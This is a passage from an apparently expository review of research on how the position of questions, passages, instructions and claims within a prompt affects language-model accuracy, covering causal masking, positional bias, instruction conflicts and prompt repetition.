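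The per-model results explain the discrepancy. The ten Llama and Gemma models average 54.7% accuracy with the block and 53.2% in the task-first order. The eleven Qwen models average 31.4% with the block and 55.7% in the task-first order, and with the block most of the smaller ones score about as well as guessing. One Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored 24.5% on SciQ with the block and 93.3% with the task first. The block evidently broke something else in the Qwen models, perhaps because they had never encountered such an attention pattern in training. The paper's text reports drops of 25 to 28 points for all three families, but its per-model figures average 13 points for Llama, 11 for Gemma and 40 for Qwen.

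The headline figure of 42.5% therefore overstates the effect. The Llama and Gemma results are better evidence than the paper suggests, because in those models removing one connection between the options and the passage lowers accuracy about as much as reversing the whole prompt.

Ok and Lee also tried the opposite intervention, called activation patching. They ran each item in both orders and copied the options' hidden states in the middle and later layers from the task-last run into the task-first run. The copied states had been computed with the passage already in context, although the passage still came after the options in the task-first run. Accuracy rose by 6.0 points to 60.5%, which closed about 40% of the gap. The model families differed in the opposite direction this time. The Qwen models gained 9 points on average, and one gained nearly 17, while the Llama models lost a point on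 average. It's also not clear what the copied states supply, because they come from a run in which the model may already have worked out which option was right. Patching could therefore copy the result of the comparison along with the information needed to make it.

The third intervention needs no access to the model's internals. Ok and Lee repeated the options after the passage, so that the second copy could draw on everything before it. All 21 models improved, by 3.8 to 14.2 points, and the average rose 8.2 points to 62.8%. This is the most consistent of the three results, although the repeated options are also right next to the answer, which may itself help. Performance was still 6.5 points below the task-last order, perhaps partly because the question itself appeared only once, before the passage.

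The interventions are good evidence that decoder-only models answer these questions largely by using the passage as they process the options, and that the task-first order prevents this. They don't show that the causal mask forces models to work this way, because a model that sees the options first could still compare them with the passage while processing the passage's tokens. The models in these experiments seem to do little of this. The mask allows a different method for each order, and training probably determines which method a model learns well. A model trained mostly on questions followed by passages might show a smaller gap between the two orders, or even a reversed one.

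### How much of a late passage the model uses

When Ok and Lee removed the passage, the models' average accuracy was almost the same as when the passage followed the options. They conclude that the models either ignore a passage in that position or cannot access it.

Other results in the same paper contradict the general claim that models can't use a passage placed last. Gemini 3 Flash scored 66.4% without the passage and 75.5% with the passage last, a gain of 9 points. Ok and Lee also traced the influence of each input token on the chosen answer by multiplying the token's vector by the gradient of the answer's score. The passage accounted for 80% of the total influence in the task-last order and 34% in the task-first order, so the models did not ignore it in either order. They may have used it badly in the task-first order, with sentences that resembled a wrong option lowering accuracy about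 as much as the relevant sentences raised it. Average accuracy would then be about the same as if the passage had no effect.

Ok and Lee gave ten of the models questions about Wikipedia passages, without answer options. They scored the answers from 0 to 100 by F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. The average was 61.2 with the passage first, 49.5 with the question first and 17.3 with no passage. Putting the question first lowered the average by about 12 points, but the models still got most of the benefit of the passage. A model can probably look for the answer to a short question while reading more easily than it can weigh four options at once.

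Putting the question first lowered scores more when the prompt also contained irrelevant passages. Ok and Lee added four passages that shared words with the question but didn't contain the answer, as a search system might return. The models scored 39.9 with the question after the five passages and 24.7 with the question before them. Nine of the ten models scored between 7 and 34 points lower with the question first, and the tenth scored 3 points lower, even though an early question gives the model a chance to use it when reading the irrelevant passages. The relevant passage always came first of the five, so in the task-first order both the question and the evidence were far from the answer. Distance and the mask may both have contributed to the lower scores.

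The lease example resembles these open questions more than the multiple-choice tests. If "When does it end?" came before the lease, a model would probably still find the date most of the time, and somewhat more often if the question came last.

### The effect of written reasoning

In all the multiple-choice results so far, the model had to answer with a letter immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning first has many more chances to compare the passage with the options. If the gap arises because the model encoded the options without the passage, reasoning should shrink it.

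With the instruction "Let's think step by step", the average gap for the 21 models fell from 14.7 to 7.5 points. The gap narrowed because the task-last score fell more (from 69.3% to 58.1%) than the task-first score (from 54.5% to 50.6%), so this result is weaker support than it appears. Ok and Lee caution that the scores with and without the instruction aren't directly comparable, since in this test they read the answer from the generated text instead of comparing the probabilities of the four letters. The paper also gives a limit of 16 output tokens for all its experiments, which would have left the models almost no room to reason if it applied here.

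The test with Gemini 3 Flash has neither problem. Ok and Lee switched off the model's built-in reasoning and read its answers from the text in both conditions. Without written reasoning, Gemini scored 87.4% with the task last and 75.5% with the task first, a gap of 11.8 points. With step-by-step reasoning, the scores rose to 92.9% and 90.9%, a gap of 2.0 points. On the high-school exams, where the gap had been largest, it fell from 18.1 points to 2.5.

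This result probably matters most for people who use current models, because many of these write reasoning by default. According to Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, thinking is always on in the company's newest models, though most of them can still answer an easy query directly. If other models behave like Gemini, the order of question and passage now makes only a small difference to accuracy on short texts. The passages in these tests ran to a few hundred words, so the same may not hold for a prompt of 100,000 tokens. A small gap in accuracy also doesn't mean that the model does the same amount of processing in both orders. It might need more reasoning to reach the same answer when the question comes first, and accuracy scores don't measure that.

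### Cases where order made little difference or the question did better first

Putting the task last often improves scores, but not always, and some of the exceptions are uninformative. Two Qwen models with 0.5 billion parameters scored half a point higher on LogiQA with the task first, but their scores of 27% to 29% were close to chance in both orders. Several of the larger models lost only about a point on SciQ, where they already answered most questions correctly.

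Other results are harder to dismiss. One instruction-tuned Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 49.2 and 48.4 in the two orders on the open-ended questions, although it had the largest gap on multiple choice. In the experiments by Shaier and colleagues, GPT-J and GPT-2 Large did about a point better with the question first on a set of deliberately difficult questions. MPT-7B Instruct scored 25.0% with the question first and 13.0% with the passage first, while its base version scored 17.0% with the question first and 43.5% with the passage first. Shaier and colleagues don't explain this reversal, but it shows that instruction tuning can change which order a model does better with. That is hard to reconcile with any account in which the attention mask alone determines the better order.

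A more recent exception is *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026), in which Ma, Zhang and colleagues asked two models whether a claim about a picture was true, for example that the cup is to the left of the bowl. The prompt also included a short hint listing the objects and their relation, and warned that the hint might be inaccurate. The hint either matched the question or swapped the two objects. The question came before the hint, after it, or both before and after it. Each condition had 192 judgements, from 48 images with two opposing claims each and two ways of labelling the answers.

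| Model and hint | Question before hint | Question after hint | Question on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, no hint | 88.0% | 88.5% | 89.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, swapped hint | 72.9% | 69.8% | 72.9% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, no hint | 85.9% | 83.9% | 90.1% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, swapped hint | 80.7% | 68.8% | 83.3% |

Without a hint, moving the question made little difference. With a swapped hint, placing the question last lowered GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy by 12 points (95% interval 5 to 19) and Qwen3-VL's by 3 points, with an interval that included zero. The hints in the table list their parts in the usual order of subject, relation and reference. When Ma and colleagues shuffled that order, even a hint that matched the question hurt Qwen3-VL more if the question came after it. Accuracy fell from 86.5% to 77.6% in one arrangement and from 84.9% to 75.5% in another.

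Ma and colleagues tested whether placing the question after a misleading hint would protect Qwen3-VL from the hint, and found no sign that it did. They studied only the models' answers, but the causal mask may explain the result, since the question's hidden states can take in the hint's error only if the hint comes first. Access to earlier material, which helps when that material is a relevant passage, could therefore hurt when it is misleading. This explanation is a guess, and the experiment is small. The experiment also moves the question relative to a line of text and leaves the image in place, so it doesn't test whether a question works better before or after the main material.

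### Where developers advise putting the question

Two of the three largest companies that build these models recommend the task-last order for long inputs in their prompting guides. For prompts of 20,000 tokens or more, Anthropic advises placing documents near the top, above the question, the instructions and any examples. It says this improves performance across all the models its guide covers, up to Claude Fable 5.2. For whole books, codebases and long videos, Google's guide to Gemini 3 also recommends putting specific instructions or questions at the end, after the data. It also suggests opening the question with a phrase such as "Based on the entire document above".

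Only Anthropic has given a figure with the advice. Willison (2024), in *Long context prompting tips*, quoted a sentence from the company's documentation saying that queries at the end can improve the quality of responses by up to 30% in tests. The sentence was still on Anthropic's long-context page in October 2025 and in the June 2026 version of its general guide, but the November 2026 version repeats the advice without the figure. The sentence gives only a maximum and leaves out which models and tasks the tests covered and how the company measured quality. A gain of that size is at least plausible, since Ok and Lee's average rose from 54.5% to 69.3%, a relative improvement of 27%, though on much shorter texts and with much smaller models.

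An early experiment with Claude 2 gives some idea of how the advice arose. The model's answers about the very end of a document got worse when worked examples stood between the document and the answer. Anthropic suggested that the added distance might be the cause, and concluded that instructions belong at the end of the prompt, where the model would recall them best. This argument is about recency, not what the question's hidden states can contain, and it wouldn't explain why Ok and Lee's models could repeat the options accurately and still choose badly.

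OpenAI's advice seems to be the opposite. One of its help articles recommends placing instructions at the beginning of the prompt and separating them from the text that follows with quotation marks or hash signs, and gives the example of a request to summarise the text below. OpenAI's general guide, *Prompt engineering*, lists the usual order of a developer's message as identity, instructions, examples and then context, but notes that the best order may depend on the model. Neither document reports a measured gain.

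The general guide supports putting context near the end because context often changes from one request to the next. Putting the unchanged material first lets the system reuse its stored keys and values, which is faster and cheaper. The cheaper order therefore depends on which part is repeated. Someone applying one instruction to a thousand leases saves money by putting the instruction first, while someone asking a thousand questions about one lease saves money by putting the lease first. Putting the material before the question also gave better answers in the experiments.

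OpenAI's newest guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, says that starting with the GPT-6.2 models, the company's main programming interface adds the contents of its top-level instructions field after the user's input. It advises developers to put instructions they want to reuse cheaply in a separate message at the start, and to keep the field for guidance that applies only to the current request. The guide doesn't report any measured effect on quality or say where to put a question about a long document. But request-specific instructions now go at the end of the prompt by default, much as Anthropic and Google recommend.

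The three companies disagree less than their main rules suggest, because the rules cover different kinds of instruction. Schmid's developer guide, *Gemini 3 Prompting*, puts roles and standing constraints at the very top and the specific instruction after the long material. The model can fully encode a rule such as "answer in French" before reading the lease, because the rule applies whatever the lease contains, whereas the meaning of "When does it end?" depends on the lease. The experiments by Shaier and colleagues and by Ok and Lee tested questions of this second kind, so they support putting a question last but don't show where a standing rule should go.

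## Experiments that move one passage, instruction or claim

Some experiments keep the whole prompt the same except for the position of one item, such as the passage that contains the answer, a rule about format, or a claim about which option is right. The item is often not the task itself, but this method tests primacy and recency more directly than swapping a question and a document. A swap changes both which of the two has access to the other and which text is next to the answer.

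Even this design changes several things at once, so it can't isolate a single cause. When the relevant passage moves from first to last place among ten, it gets closer to the answer. Its tokens can now attend to the other nine passages, whose tokens can no longer attend to it. Each of those nine also moves one place earlier, so a misleading passage may end up first.

### The U-shaped curve

Most of these experiments follow a design by Liu, Lin and colleagues in *Lost in the Middle* (2023). They took 2,655 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a Wikipedia passage containing the answer. They mixed each answer passage with 9, 19 or 29 others that a search system had ranked as relevant but that didn't contain the answer. They put the question after all the passages and changed only the position of the answer passage.

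The six models tested often did best when the answer passage was first or last, so a graph of accuracy against position was U-shaped. GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy could fall by more than 20% between the best and worst positions. It answered 56.1% of the questions correctly with no passages and 88.3% with only the relevant one. When the relevant passage was in the middle of 20 or 30, the model scored lower than it did with no passages.

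Even then, not every model showed the U-shaped curve. The Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters did better only with late passages, while the versions with 13 and 70 billion did better with passages at either end. Instruction tuning didn't create the curve, since the MPT-30B base model had it too. Tuning reduced the difference between the best and worst positions from nearly 10 points to about 4. Flan-UL2, whose encoder has no causal mask, varied by only 1.9 points on prompts no longer than those in its training. On longer prompts it also did worse in the middle, so the mask can't be the only source of the effect.

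Theories of position bias predict, from the model's architecture, a similar dip in the influence of text in the middle of the prompt. Chowdhury found that this influence fell further relative to that of the most recent text during the first 100 training steps.

### A question on both sides of the material

Liu and colleagues also tested the position of the question by putting a second copy of it before the passages, so that the model could use the question while processing them.

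The researchers used two tasks to compare prompts that had the query only at the end with prompts that had it at both ends. In the first task, the prompt listed 75, 140 or 300 pairs of random identifiers, and the model had to return the value paired with a given key. With the key only at the end, the lowest accuracy was 45.6%. With the key at both ends, every model was nearly perfect at all three lengths. In the second task, the set of Google questions, repeating the question raised accuracy slightly when the passage containing the answer came first and lowered it slightly when that passage was anywhere else.

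The difference probably comes from what each task requires. Finding a key only requires an exact match, so a model that has already read the key can check each pair as it processes it and mark the matching one in a way that later positions can easily find. The distractor passages came from a search for the question, so they all resemble it and nearly all are on the right topic. An early copy of the question can help the model recognise passages on that topic, but working out which one contains the answer takes more than matching.

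This explanation is untested, because the study measured only answers. The models could also use the first copy of the key when processing the second, which may have helped by itself. Still, the gain is hard to explain unless the models used the early key when processing the pairs. Ok and Lee's models seemed to make little use of the answer options when processing a passage that came after them. A decoder-only model may therefore be able to use an early task for simple matching but not for a comparison that takes several steps.

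Both prompts began with a general instruction, such as to extract the value for the specified key. Only the specific question moved, so the test doesn't show what happens when the prompt doesn't begin by indicating the kind of task.

### Curves with only one high end

Later experiments found other shapes. *Mixing Matters* (Behera, Solanki and Anand, 2026) compared a transformer with two state-space models on 800 of the same Google questions, with ten passages each. The three models had 2.7 or 2.8 billion parameters and the same training corpus. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the answer passage moved from the middle to either end.

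| Model | Moved to the start | Moved to the end |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | +5.2 | +7.5 |
| State-space model, version 1 | −0.1 | +7.7 |
| State-space model, version 2 | −1.8 | +10.5 |

All three models did better with late passages, but only the transformer also had an advantage for early ones. One possible reason is that a transformer's later tokens can attend directly to the first passage, whereas a state-space model keeps only a running summary. But the models also differ in depth and position encoding, so Behera and colleagues don't attribute the result to attention alone. They also compared two more closely matched models, which had 8 billion parameters each and the same training data. One of them had a few attention layers, and that model's early advantage was 1.9 points larger, but the 95% interval (−0.6 to 4.4) includes zero.

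The wording and layout of the prompt mattered at least as much. On 200 questions, changing the template cut the transformer's early advantage from 7.0 points to 0.5. Putting the question both before and after the passages raised a state-space model's early advantage from zero to 10.3 points. Putting the question only before the passages cut the late advantage from 7.0 points to 1.0.

These last two results suggest that a passage benefits from being next to the question. When the question moved to the front, the last passage lost most of its advantage, even though it was still the closest to the answer. The small gain for the first passage when Liu and colleagues added a question in front also fits this explanation. But with only 200 questions, estimates like these can easily be off by 5 points, and the researchers call all their ten-passage results exploratory.

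A much larger early advantage appears when the questions are about pictures. In *Lost at the End*, Liu, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters two sets of these questions, with Wikipedia passages from a search system. With ten passages, all three models scored 16 to 26 points higher on both sets when the answer passage was first than when it was last. In five of the six combinations of model and question set, putting the answer passage last was no better than putting it in the middle, even with 20 passages. Removing the picture didn't shrink the gap between first and last in any of the three combinations tested, so the effect doesn't depend on having an image in the prompt.

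The gap shrank only in the largest of three sizes of one model, and even there it was still 10.5 points. These are the scores on the first set of questions:

| Parameters | Answer passage first | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 40.7% | 26.6% | 26.2% |
| 7 billion | 45.2% | 32.3% | 28.6% |
| 32 billion | 47.8% | 40.5% | 37.3% |

The errors help explain the gap. The 32-billion-parameter model took its answer from a wrong passage more often as the answer passage moved back, from 20.8% of cases when it was first to 41.8% when it was last. When the answer passage isn't first, a wrong passage is, and that passage may also benefit from being first. Liu, Gu and colleagues also found that a second passage containing the answer added little if the first passage already contained it. They suggest training models on sets of passages in which the answer can be anywhere, but they didn't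 test this.

### Finding an item by its place

Models can have trouble finding the last items of a list, which suggests that they don't simply have better access to recent text. In *The Position Curse*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) asked models for items by number, for example the second letter from the end. Claude Opus 4.6 got this wrong 27% of the time with a list of four letters. With 20 items, the Qwen3.5 model with 9 billion parameters found the right item 83.9% of the time when counting from the start and 16.1% when counting from the end. It could state the length of such lists almost perfectly, so it wasn't simply unable to count.

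The causal mask may explain part of this. While processing the third item, a model can record that it is third from the start but not its place from the end, because the mask blocks access to later items. The model has to work that out after the list ends, by subtracting from the total or by counting back. It can do this in written reasoning, which raised average accuracy on these tasks from 63% to 94% in a Qwen3.6 model with 35 billion parameters, though smaller models gained little or nothing.

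Accuracy also depends on training. After Zhang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model on questions about position, its accuracy on Python expressions that count from the end of a list rose from 17% to 71%. These tests identify text by its position, whereas the passage experiments have the model look for content. The results show that text identified by position can be hard to find even when it is close to the answer.

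### Moving rules and examples

Moving an instruction is closer to moving the task. Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Order Matters*, gave models writing tasks with seven constraints, such as a required language, a ban on commas or a set of keywords. They measured how difficult each type of constraint was by how often models failed to follow it, then tested twelve orders of the same constraints. Each order got a score:

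(pairs in hard-to-easy order − pairs in easy-to-hard order) / all pairs

Llama 3 8B followed 61.0% of the constraints when they were ordered from hardest to easiest, and 53.3% when they were ordered from easiest to hardest. It followed all seven in only 3.5% and 2.0% of cases, respectively. When the user added the constraints one at a time over several turns, the gap between the two orders grew to about 25 points.

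Primacy accounts for some of this. Compliance with constraints on the language of the answer, which are hard and so came early in the better order, rose from 28.2% to 67.1%. But compliance with format and keyword constraints, which are easier and tended to come late in that order, also rose, by 7 to 9 points. Compliance with content constraints fell from 81.2% to 74.6%. The position of each constraint therefore can't explain the whole effect, and what comes before a constraint seems to matter too.

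Other studies found no such pattern. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) found no consistent link between an instruction's place in a list of up to ten and how often models followed it. Models generally followed instructions in the middle at least as often as those at the ends. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, moved one rule through five places in a 250-line file that the coding agent Claude Code reads when it starts. The rule told the agent to begin every function with a certain comment. Over 50 sessions for each place, McMillan found no detectable effect of position, although the experiment would very probably have detected a difference of 10 points. A smaller effect is still possible, and a Bayesian analysis did not support the claim that there was no effect. The odds that the agent followed the rule fell by about 5.6% with each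 function it wrote. Growing distance from the rule could explain this, but the decline was uneven and appeared in only two of the three tasks where the agent wrote many functions.

Moving a whole block of rules gave mixed results. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, put up to 160 rules either in the system prompt, which the developer writes and the model reads first, or in the user's message. With all 160 rules, two models did better when the rules were in the user's message, two did worse, and a fifth did equally well either way.

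In an experiment in *The Compliance Gap* (2026), models followed identical instructions 26% of the time when they were in a tool's description and 65% of the time when the prompt repeated them. The wording of the instructions explained 36% of the variation in compliance, and their position explained 9%. The increase to 65% isn't purely an effect of position, because the models were given the instructions twice.

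An instruction can also work better near the text it concerns than at the end of the prompt. *MGAL* (2026) tests models on long documents by having them choose the sentences that fill gaps in the text. The models did better as the instructions moved closer to the gap. For a gap near the beginning, this means moving the instructions farther from where the model writes its answer.

Worked examples often help most when placed early in the prompt. In *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt*, Cobbina and Zhou (2025) moved a fixed block of five examples among four positions, testing ten models and eight tasks. Averaged over the models, placing the examples at the start of the system prompt gave the largest gains on the four tasks they compared. Placing them after the question changed over 30% of the answers on question-answering tasks without improving accuracy. The best position varied by model. On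 school arithmetic problems, when the examples moved from the start of the prompt to after the question, the share of improved answers fell from 42% to 11% for Llama 3 3B but rose from 21.5% to 88% for Llama 3 70B.

That last move also changes the position of the question. When the examples come after the question, its hidden states can't include information from them, and the question is no longer next to the answer. Either change could hurt performance, and the experiment can't separate their effects.

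### Which of two conflicting instructions wins

Position should matter most when two instructions conflict and a model can't follow both. If models always followed the later one, users could override anything earlier in the prompt. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 916 runs with nine models working as coding agents. Each agent received two incompatible style rules, and the experiment swapped their places.

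The system prompt, the project file and the user's instruction tied for first, with an average rank of 2.22 each. Descriptions of tools ranked 3.78 and descriptions of skills (reusable procedures for the agent) 4.56. The user's instruction comes last in the prompt, so it should have ranked first alone if later text had priority. But the five places differ in more than position, and a model may have learned to treat a tool description as background information. Only six of the nine models individually produced this ranking.

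Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, separated the effect of an instruction's position from that of its source. They ran 14 open models, 12 of them both with and without reasoning, and scored almost 1.9 million replies. In one experiment, they put the same two conflicting lines either in one message or in two. The table shows, for four of the models run without reasoning, how often replies followed the first line, among those that followed either line.

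| Model | Both lines in one message | Separate messages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 86.5% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3 14B | 84.6% | 25.7% |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 84.6% | 62.7% |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 89.2% | 53.5% |

Across all 26 combinations of model and reasoning setting, the first line won 72% to 95% of the time when both lines were in one message, but only 23% to 63% of the time when they were in separate messages. In 16 of the 26, the later message won more often than the earlier one. Splitting the message adds only a few marker tokens and hardly changes the distance between the lines, so neither the causal mask nor a general decline of influence with distance predicts the reversal. Training on conversations might explain it, because a later message often corrects or replaces an earlier one, whereas two lines in the same message usually both apply.

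The source of an instruction also mattered, though not always as developers intend. In tasks about choosing a tool or a file location, models followed a policy at the start of the prompt over a competing instruction less often when the policy was a real system message than when it was a user message labeled as coming from the operator. This held for all 26 combinations, with differences of 6 to 49 points.

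When documents conflict, the size of an order effect also depends on their wording. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave a small Gemma 4 model two short texts that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and asked which to use. To cancel out any general preference for one of the words, Fitch tested each pair in four versions, swapping both the order of the texts and the word each recommended.

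The model favoured the first text in all ten conditions. Moving a word's text from second to first place multiplied the odds of that word by about 1.4 in the condition with the weakest effect and by almost 6 in the one with the strongest, although only the headings and sentences around the disagreement differed. When the texts themselves presented one source as an official guideline and the other as a recent team update, this framing had about four times as much effect as the order. The study used only 13 word pairs and one model, but the variation between conditions is a good reason to distrust any estimate of primacy from a single template.

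### A false claim before or after the question

The same model can show primacy for one kind of text and recency for another. In *Position Matters More Than Channel*, Ni (2026) took 300 multiple-choice questions that Qwen3.5-27B had answered correctly in all seven trial runs and added a note claiming that a particular wrong option was right. Some notes made only the claim, for example "The answer is B", and others added a persuasive but false argument. Without a note, the model got 0.9% of the questions wrong.

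The note went at the end of the system message, at the top of the user's message before the question, or after the answer options. In every case, the model had to write two to four sentences of explanation before choosing an answer. Ni later repeated the experiment with independently written prompts. The table shows how often the model answered wrongly.

| Note | System message | Before the question | After the options |
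|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 10.9% | 14.3% | 21.7% |
| Claim and argument | 61.7% | 67.2% | 40.4% |
| Claim only, second wording | 13.2% | 12.5% | 15.0% |
| Claim and argument, second wording | 59.2% | 61.5% | 37.4% |

A claim on its own misled the model most when it came after the options, close to the answer. A claim with an argument misled it most when it came before the question. The second result held up much better when the prompt was reworded. The effect of the argument was still over 20 points larger in the early positions, but the difference for the bare claim shrank to about 2 points. Ni counts this as a replication of both patterns, and the direction is the same, but how much position matters for a bare claim evidently depends on the prompt's wording.

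The system message and the top of the user's message both come before the question, so comparing them shows the effect of the message type with almost no change of position. The note did less harm in the system message, by 3.4 points for the bare claim and 5.6 points for the argument. This doesn't contradict the large effect of message boundaries that Laddha and colleagues found. They used two competing instructions, and the boundary may have signalled which one replaced the other, whereas Ni's note had no competing instruction.

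Wording again mattered about as much as position. A note attributed to an authority, such as the session organiser or a named professor, raised the error rate by 10 to 25 percentage points compared with a note from another participant. A confident tone raised it by 16 to 27 points compared with a hesitant one. When placed after the options, a bare claim from a hesitant participant produced an error rate of 6.6%, and one from a confident organiser produced 49.9%.

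The causal mask could plausibly explain the reversal. If an argument comes before the question, every token of the question and the options can attend to it, so the model may process the options in a way that already favours the wrong one. If the argument comes after the options, it can't affect their hidden states, and its tokens can attend to the question, which may make its flaws easier to detect. A bare claim contains almost nothing that could change how the model interprets the question, so its effect may depend more on how close it is to the answer.

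Ni measured only behaviour, so this account remains a hypothesis. It does fit Ma and colleagues' finding that misleading hints also harmed GPT-4.1-mini's performance more when they came before the question.

### Why no single recency rule fits

Moving an item later in a prompt changes its distance from the question and the answer, the earlier text that can affect how the model processes it, and the later text that it can affect. A recency rule treats these as one change, but they can have opposite effects, and their relative importance depends on the item. A bare claim is usable as soon as the model reads it, so placing it near the answer may be enough. An argument or an example can change how the model interprets the text after it, which is a reason to place it early. A question about a lease, such as "When does it end?", benefits from coming after the lease.

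A primacy rule fails for the same reason, and also because the effect of position is partly a convention that models learn. When two lines conflict, a model can follow the first if both are in one message but the second if they are in separate messages. This difference comes from how people use messages, not from how attention is computed. Different training could produce a different convention, which would explain why the best place for rules and examples differs between models with similar designs.

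Greater influence also does not mean more processing in the other senses. In a standard transformer with 8 billion parameters, moving a short note 200 tokens later adds less than 1% to the arithmetic on its tokens. A move of roughly that kind doubled the error rate from Ni's bare claim with one wording and barely changed it with another.

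## Experiments that add tokens but no information

Moving a task or a passage changes several things at once. A cleaner test keeps the prompt in order and adds tokens after it that carry no new information. In the task-last version of the running example, only position 1,020 can draw on the complete question before the answer begins. Adding 300 full stops after the question raises the number of such positions to 301. In a model with 8 billion parameters, processing the full stops takes about 5 trillion operations, roughly 15 times as many as processing the question's own tokens, but adds almost no serial depth. Any improvement in the answers would suggest that the model had too little computation available to process the question.

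Researchers add either filler tokens or a second copy of the whole prompt. Filler tokens, such as rows of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, contain nothing about the problem. The second copy adds no new information either, but its tokens can draw on all of the first copy. Filler therefore tests the effect of extra computation alone, while repetition also tests the effect of a second reading.

Even filler doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of extra computation, because it also puts the question farther from the answer, changes where attention goes and makes the prompt look unusual. For this reason, *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) does not attribute its results to extra computation alone.

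### Giving the model the whole prompt twice

In early 2025, Leviathan and colleagues tested prompt repetition on seven models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, asking the models not to reason. They used seven sets of questions and ran the three multiple-choice sets twice, once with the question before the options and once with it after. This gave 70 comparisons between one copy of a prompt and two. Two copies did significantly better in 47 comparisons and significantly worse in none. The threshold for significance was lenient (p below 0.1), but if repetition had no effect, only about seven of the 70 comparisons would pass it by chance, and about half of those would be losses.

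The gains were larger when the options came before the question. In that order, only the second copy of the options could draw on the question. This fits Ok and Lee's finding that repeating the answer options after the passage helped all their models.

The largest gain came from a task in which the model reads 50 names and then has to give the 25th. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite got 21.3% right with one copy of the prompt and 97.3% with two. The request comes after the names, so the model can use it while processing the names only in the second copy. A third copy often raised scores further on this task and on a similar one, which asks for the name between two others. Leviathan and colleagues designed both tasks to show the method at its best, so these gains are weak evidence of how much repetition helps with ordinary prompts.

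A control prompt with full stops in place of the second copy did not improve accuracy, so the benefit in these tests came from reading the prompt again and not from its extra length.

The benefit nearly disappeared when the models were told to think step by step. Two copies won 5 of 28 comparisons, lost 1 and made no significant difference in 22. Leviathan and colleagues expected this, because written reasoning often begins by restating part of the prompt. *Echoes as Anchors* (2026) describes reasoning models doing so without being told to, and argues that the restatement helps them refocus their attention on the prompt. A restated question comes after the whole prompt, as a second copy would, so a model that writes one has less to gain from a copy supplied by the user.

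*Replay Before You Reply* (2026) later reported a similar result for one model, Qwen2.5-32B. Repeating the question raised the model's average score on five sets of questions by 3.1 points when the prompt demanded a direct answer, but by only 0.7 points with the default prompts. Scores rose on every set in both conditions.

### Repeating part of the prompt

Repeating the question alone had no significant effect in *Asking Again and Again* (Shaier, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2024), though it should have helped if a second copy worked by making the model concentrate on the question. Five models each answered 500 questions from each of three collections, with the question included one, three or five times. With the passage before the question, for example, GPT-4o-mini scored 58%, 58% and 59% on the collection that requires combining several facts. Placing the question on both sides of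 the passage didn't help either. The largest gain was 6 points, for Llama 3.1 8B answering from memory without a passage.

This null result is compatible with the gains from full repetition. When the question follows the passage, its first copy can already draw on the whole passage, and another copy adds only a few more positions that can do the same. The passage itself is not repeated. Its tokens can draw on the question when the question appears both before and after the passage, but ordinary reading questions may not need that. The experiment could also have missed a small benefit, because several models already answered over 95% of the questions in the easiest collection, and with 500 questions a difference of 2 or 3 percentage points is hard to distinguish from chance.

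*PARTREP* (Widjaja, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines which parts of a prompt are worth repeating. Its method repeats about 15% of the prompt's tokens at the end, after the line "Pay attention to these key tokens". It picks the tokens the model would find hardest to predict from the text before them, on the theory that the rest of the prompt gives few clues to them. A small added network estimates this difficulty partway through the model's first pass over the prompt, so the model doesn't have to process the prompt twice.

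Across seven sets of questions, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters averaged 66.9% with one copy of the prompt, 68.5% with two and 68.3% with the selected tokens. On one of the sets, Widjaja and colleagues also tried repeating random tokens or the most predictable ones, which helped much less. The number of added positions therefore can't explain the gain, at least in a model of this size. The content of the added tokens matters, even though it is already in the prompt. In a Llama model, appending isolated fragments of words gave 61.5% on the same set of questions, appending the whole words gave 64.6%, and including a neighbouring word on each side gave 66.0%.

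Full repetition also did harm in some cases. These are the scores on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge:

| Model | One copy | Two copies | Selected tokens repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 62.5% | 60.3% | 63.2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.1% | 54.8% | 54.3% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 74.0% | 72.9% | 75.8% |

The losses are small, but they are a reason not to generalize from the 47 wins without a loss. Widjaja and colleagues suggest that the longer prompt itself may hurt these models' performance.

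### Filler tokens in earlier models

For several years, filler seemed to do nothing for ordinary language models. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) cites two sets of tests from 2023 in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than when they answered immediately. GPT-4 did gain about 10 points on a set of school maths problems that year, but it showed no clear gain on three other kinds of maths task.

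Pfau and colleagues asked whether transformers were unable to use filler or had just not learned to. They trained small Llama models, with 34 million parameters and four layers, on a task called 3SUM. The model reads a list of items, each a short tuple of digits, and must decide whether any three add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. With 12 items, accuracy was 66%, close to guessing, when models answered immediately and 100% when a row of dots came before the answer.

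The dots can help because the problem splits into independent parts. At each dot, the model can add one pair of items in one layer, then look in the next layer for a third item that completes the sum. At the answer position, it then only has to check whether it found one at any dot. Twelve items make 66 pairs, and with enough dots the model can examine them all in parallel.

The models needed a particular kind of training example to learn this. Training on dots alone left accuracy at about 71% for lists of 14 items, the same as with no dots. The models succeeded when half of the training examples showed written working that handled each pair independently, a method that a model can carry out in parallel across the dots. When each step of the written working depended on the results of earlier steps, as in most human reasoning, almost none of the models learned to use the dots. Most reasoning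 in ordinary text is of this dependent kind, which may be why earlier language models didn't benefit from filler.

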